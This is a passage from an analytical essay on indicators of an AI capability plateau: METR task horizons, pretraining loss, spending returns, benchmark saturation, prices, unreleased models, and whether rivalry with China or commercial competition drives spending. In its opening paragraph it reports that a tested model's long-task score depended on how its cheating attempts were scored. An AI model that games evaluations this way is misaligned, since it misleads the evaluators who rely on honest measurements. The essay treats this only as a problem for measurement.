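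The measure also needs tasks that are hard enough to challenge the best models. METR's original tasks stopped being hard enough in 2026, and disputes about scoring began to matter more than the models' abilities. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. A 24-fold uncertainty could hide a bend until AI had reached 96% of its ceiling.

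One remedy is to add longer tasks, as METR did in November. Another is to require a higher success rate on existing tasks. Marcus points out that METR's tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95% success. A higher threshold would help detect a plateau in reliability, which the 50% horizon could miss.

### Which indicators should we watch?

No single indicator can settle the question, but a technical plateau should eventually show up in all of these:

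| Indicator | If progress continues | If AI reaches a technical plateau | Early or late sign? | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss against compute | Falls as compute grows | Stops falling even with more compute | Early | An unknown floor; gains from other kinds of training |
| Capability gained per doubling of spending | Holds steady or falls slowly | Falls close to zero | Fairly early | Unreleased models; spending on other things |
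| Time for new benchmarks to saturate | Stays short | Grows, as scores stall well below the maximum | Fairly late | Test questions in training data; questions that start out too easy |
| Price of a fixed capability | Falls much faster than hardware gets cheaper | Keeps falling for a while, then slows | Late | Price wars; copying from stronger models |
| Success on long real-world work | Rises | Levels off | Late | Missing information or permissions |
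| Investment | Grows if customers keep paying more | Falls once buyers and lenders notice | Late for a technical plateau, early for an economic stall | Fear of a rival; optimism; government support |

Pretraining loss gives the earliest warning because developers can measure it before they refine and release a model. But a flat loss is weak evidence of a general plateau. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

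Loss figures can also mislead because they are averages per token, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were 10% longer, a model that predicted text equally well would have a 10% higher loss. Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for the change, though he doubts that measurement error explains the graph's shape. Developers could avoid the problem by reporting loss per byte of text.

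To interpret a change in loss, we also need to know how much compute the developer used to train the model. The scaling law may still hold if the loss stays flat because the developer didn't increase compute, but if it stays flat after a tenfold increase, something has gone wrong or the loss is near its floor. OpenAI published its losses without the compute used to reach them, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

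The second indicator is easier to estimate. At its recent growth rate, capital spending by the largest technology companies doubles roughly every 16 months. Combined with the yearly gains in the ECI record, that gives about 8 points for each doubling of spending before reasoning models and 18 afterwards. Returns improved by this measure, mainly because developers found a better method. A fall back to 8 would be a slowdown, while a fall to 1 or 2 would be very close to a plateau even if companies were still spending more every year.

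Kaplan also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to IT之家. Grok 3 had taken about four times that many in early 2025. Better models that need less compute are a good sign that methods are still improving, which a graph of the largest training runs would not show.

The time it takes to saturate a benchmark depends partly on how hard its makers made it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, reports that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. It also reports documented cases of questions from widely used tests leaking into training data. A good check for such leaks is to write new questions of the same kind. If a model does well on the old questions and badly on the new ones, it has probably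 memorized answers.

Prices are a late sign of a plateau, because matching existing capabilities can keep getting cheaper after the frontier stalls. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a given benchmark score in reasoning, mathematics and science has fallen 13-fold a year on average. Hardware improvements alone would lower it only about 1.5-fold a year. If the decline slowed to that rate, better methods would probably have stopped cutting costs, and the frontier might have stalled years earlier.

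### Telling a halt from a limit

Outsiders see only the models that companies release. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos, but that reading no longer held once its internal models were included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A company that held back such models for safety reasons could appear to have reached a plateau while its best systems kept improving.

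A deliberate halt should look different from a technical limit. In a halt, companies would stop increasing the size of their training runs, but small experiments would still find better methods. If companies agreed not to go below a certain pretraining loss, as Pachocki proposed, their losses might cluster just above it. Under a technical limit, their losses would more likely be scattered, since companies use different methods and data.

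The clearest difference between a halt and a technical plateau would appear when the halt ended. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays Anthropic's warning that developers could use a halt to find better ways of training. If they did, capability would jump once the limit was lifted. A technical plateau would leave no unused improvements to cause such a jump. Independent evaluators with access to internal models could tell the two apart well before the halt ended.

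### What would change experts' minds?

Some experts who seem to disagree about AI are using different definitions or predicting different things. But Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. They group the remaining disagreements into those about the limits of current methods, how fast society adopts AI, and how suddenly its capabilities might grow. Only the first and last bear directly on a technical plateau, because slow adoption by companies is little evidence of whether the next model will be better.

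They recommend that governments choose in advance which observations would make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would count against forecasts that advanced AI is still far away. They also want independent evaluators to keep some test questions secret and replace them often, and forecasters to build a record of predictions that have come true or failed. The field has too few such predictions to know whose methods work.

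Nobody has agreed on a similar trigger for a plateau. One possibility is a period in which developers greatly increase training compute but the ECI record hardly moves. One year would be too short, since the record barely moved for 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o before it jumped with o1. Two years without a clear gain would be much stronger evidence, provided that evaluators could see the unreleased models, but this test would identify a plateau only two years after it began.

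### How could we tell whether rivalry is the cause?

Sarma and colleagues also suggest asking how forecasts would change under different investment or diplomatic conditions. That is the right way to investigate cause, because rivalry between states and competition for customers would both lead to continued spending most of the time. We can only tell them apart when they would affect spending differently.

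In Tullock's model of a contest, total spending falls sharply when one side becomes much more effective than the other. If fear of a close Chinese rival drives American spending, that spending should grow more slowly as the American lead grows. That lead would give companies competing for customers no reason to slow down.

The evidence from autumn 2026 fits commercial competition better than rivalry between states. China seemed to be falling further behind, but American technology companies kept increasing their spending quickly. This is only weak evidence, because companies plan data centres well in advance and, as Qian argues, American leaders may not feel safe even with a larger lead. A sudden Chinese lead would be a better test. If rivalry matters, American public funding should rise within a budget cycle, and it should rise most for abilities with military uses, such as finding software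 flaws. A general rise that included video generators would suggest that customer demand was the cause instead.

China's response to tighter export controls is evidence of its motives. A government that fears falling behind would probably spend more on domestic chips even if they were a poor investment, while companies that care only about profit would probably rent chips abroad or concentrate on smaller models. China's order that state-funded data centres use domestic chips looks like the act of a worried government. But its chip programmes began before the controls, so they would have to grow faster after each tightening to support that reading. Even that would not be enough, because China could want independence from foreign chips without trying to build the best AI. Beijing would also have to put more computing power into frontier models than Chinese companies could justify to their customers.

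If tighter controls work, they should make rivalry with China less urgent for the United States. Amodei says a larger lead would let American companies slow down. If they got that lead and kept going at full speed, competition with each other would be the more likely reason. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, as the most important in AI. We could test this explanation by comparing release dates. If American companies hurry out new models after an American competitor's release but not after a Chinese one, they are probably more worried about losing customers than about China.

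The most revealing case would be if investors lost confidence and the largest companies cut their spending. If Washington then made up most of the difference, paying for new frontier models without expecting a profit, that would be strong evidence that rivalry can keep inputs growing. We would have to look at what the money bought, because a government might also rescue AI companies to protect banks, jobs or the stock market. If Washington let spending fall while its leaders still talked about beating China, rivalry would have failed to keep inputs growing once private investment fell.

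Opposition to a slowdown is harder to interpret. The Indian Express reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed with Amodei's call for one. Huang's company sells AI chips, so he would have a reason to object even if China had no AI industry. China could help show whether Trump's opposition comes from fear of a rival or a wish for economic growth by offering an equal limit with inspections that American experts trusted. Trump would have a strong reason to accept if he refused to slow down only because of China, but he would probably still refuse if he mainly wanted growth.
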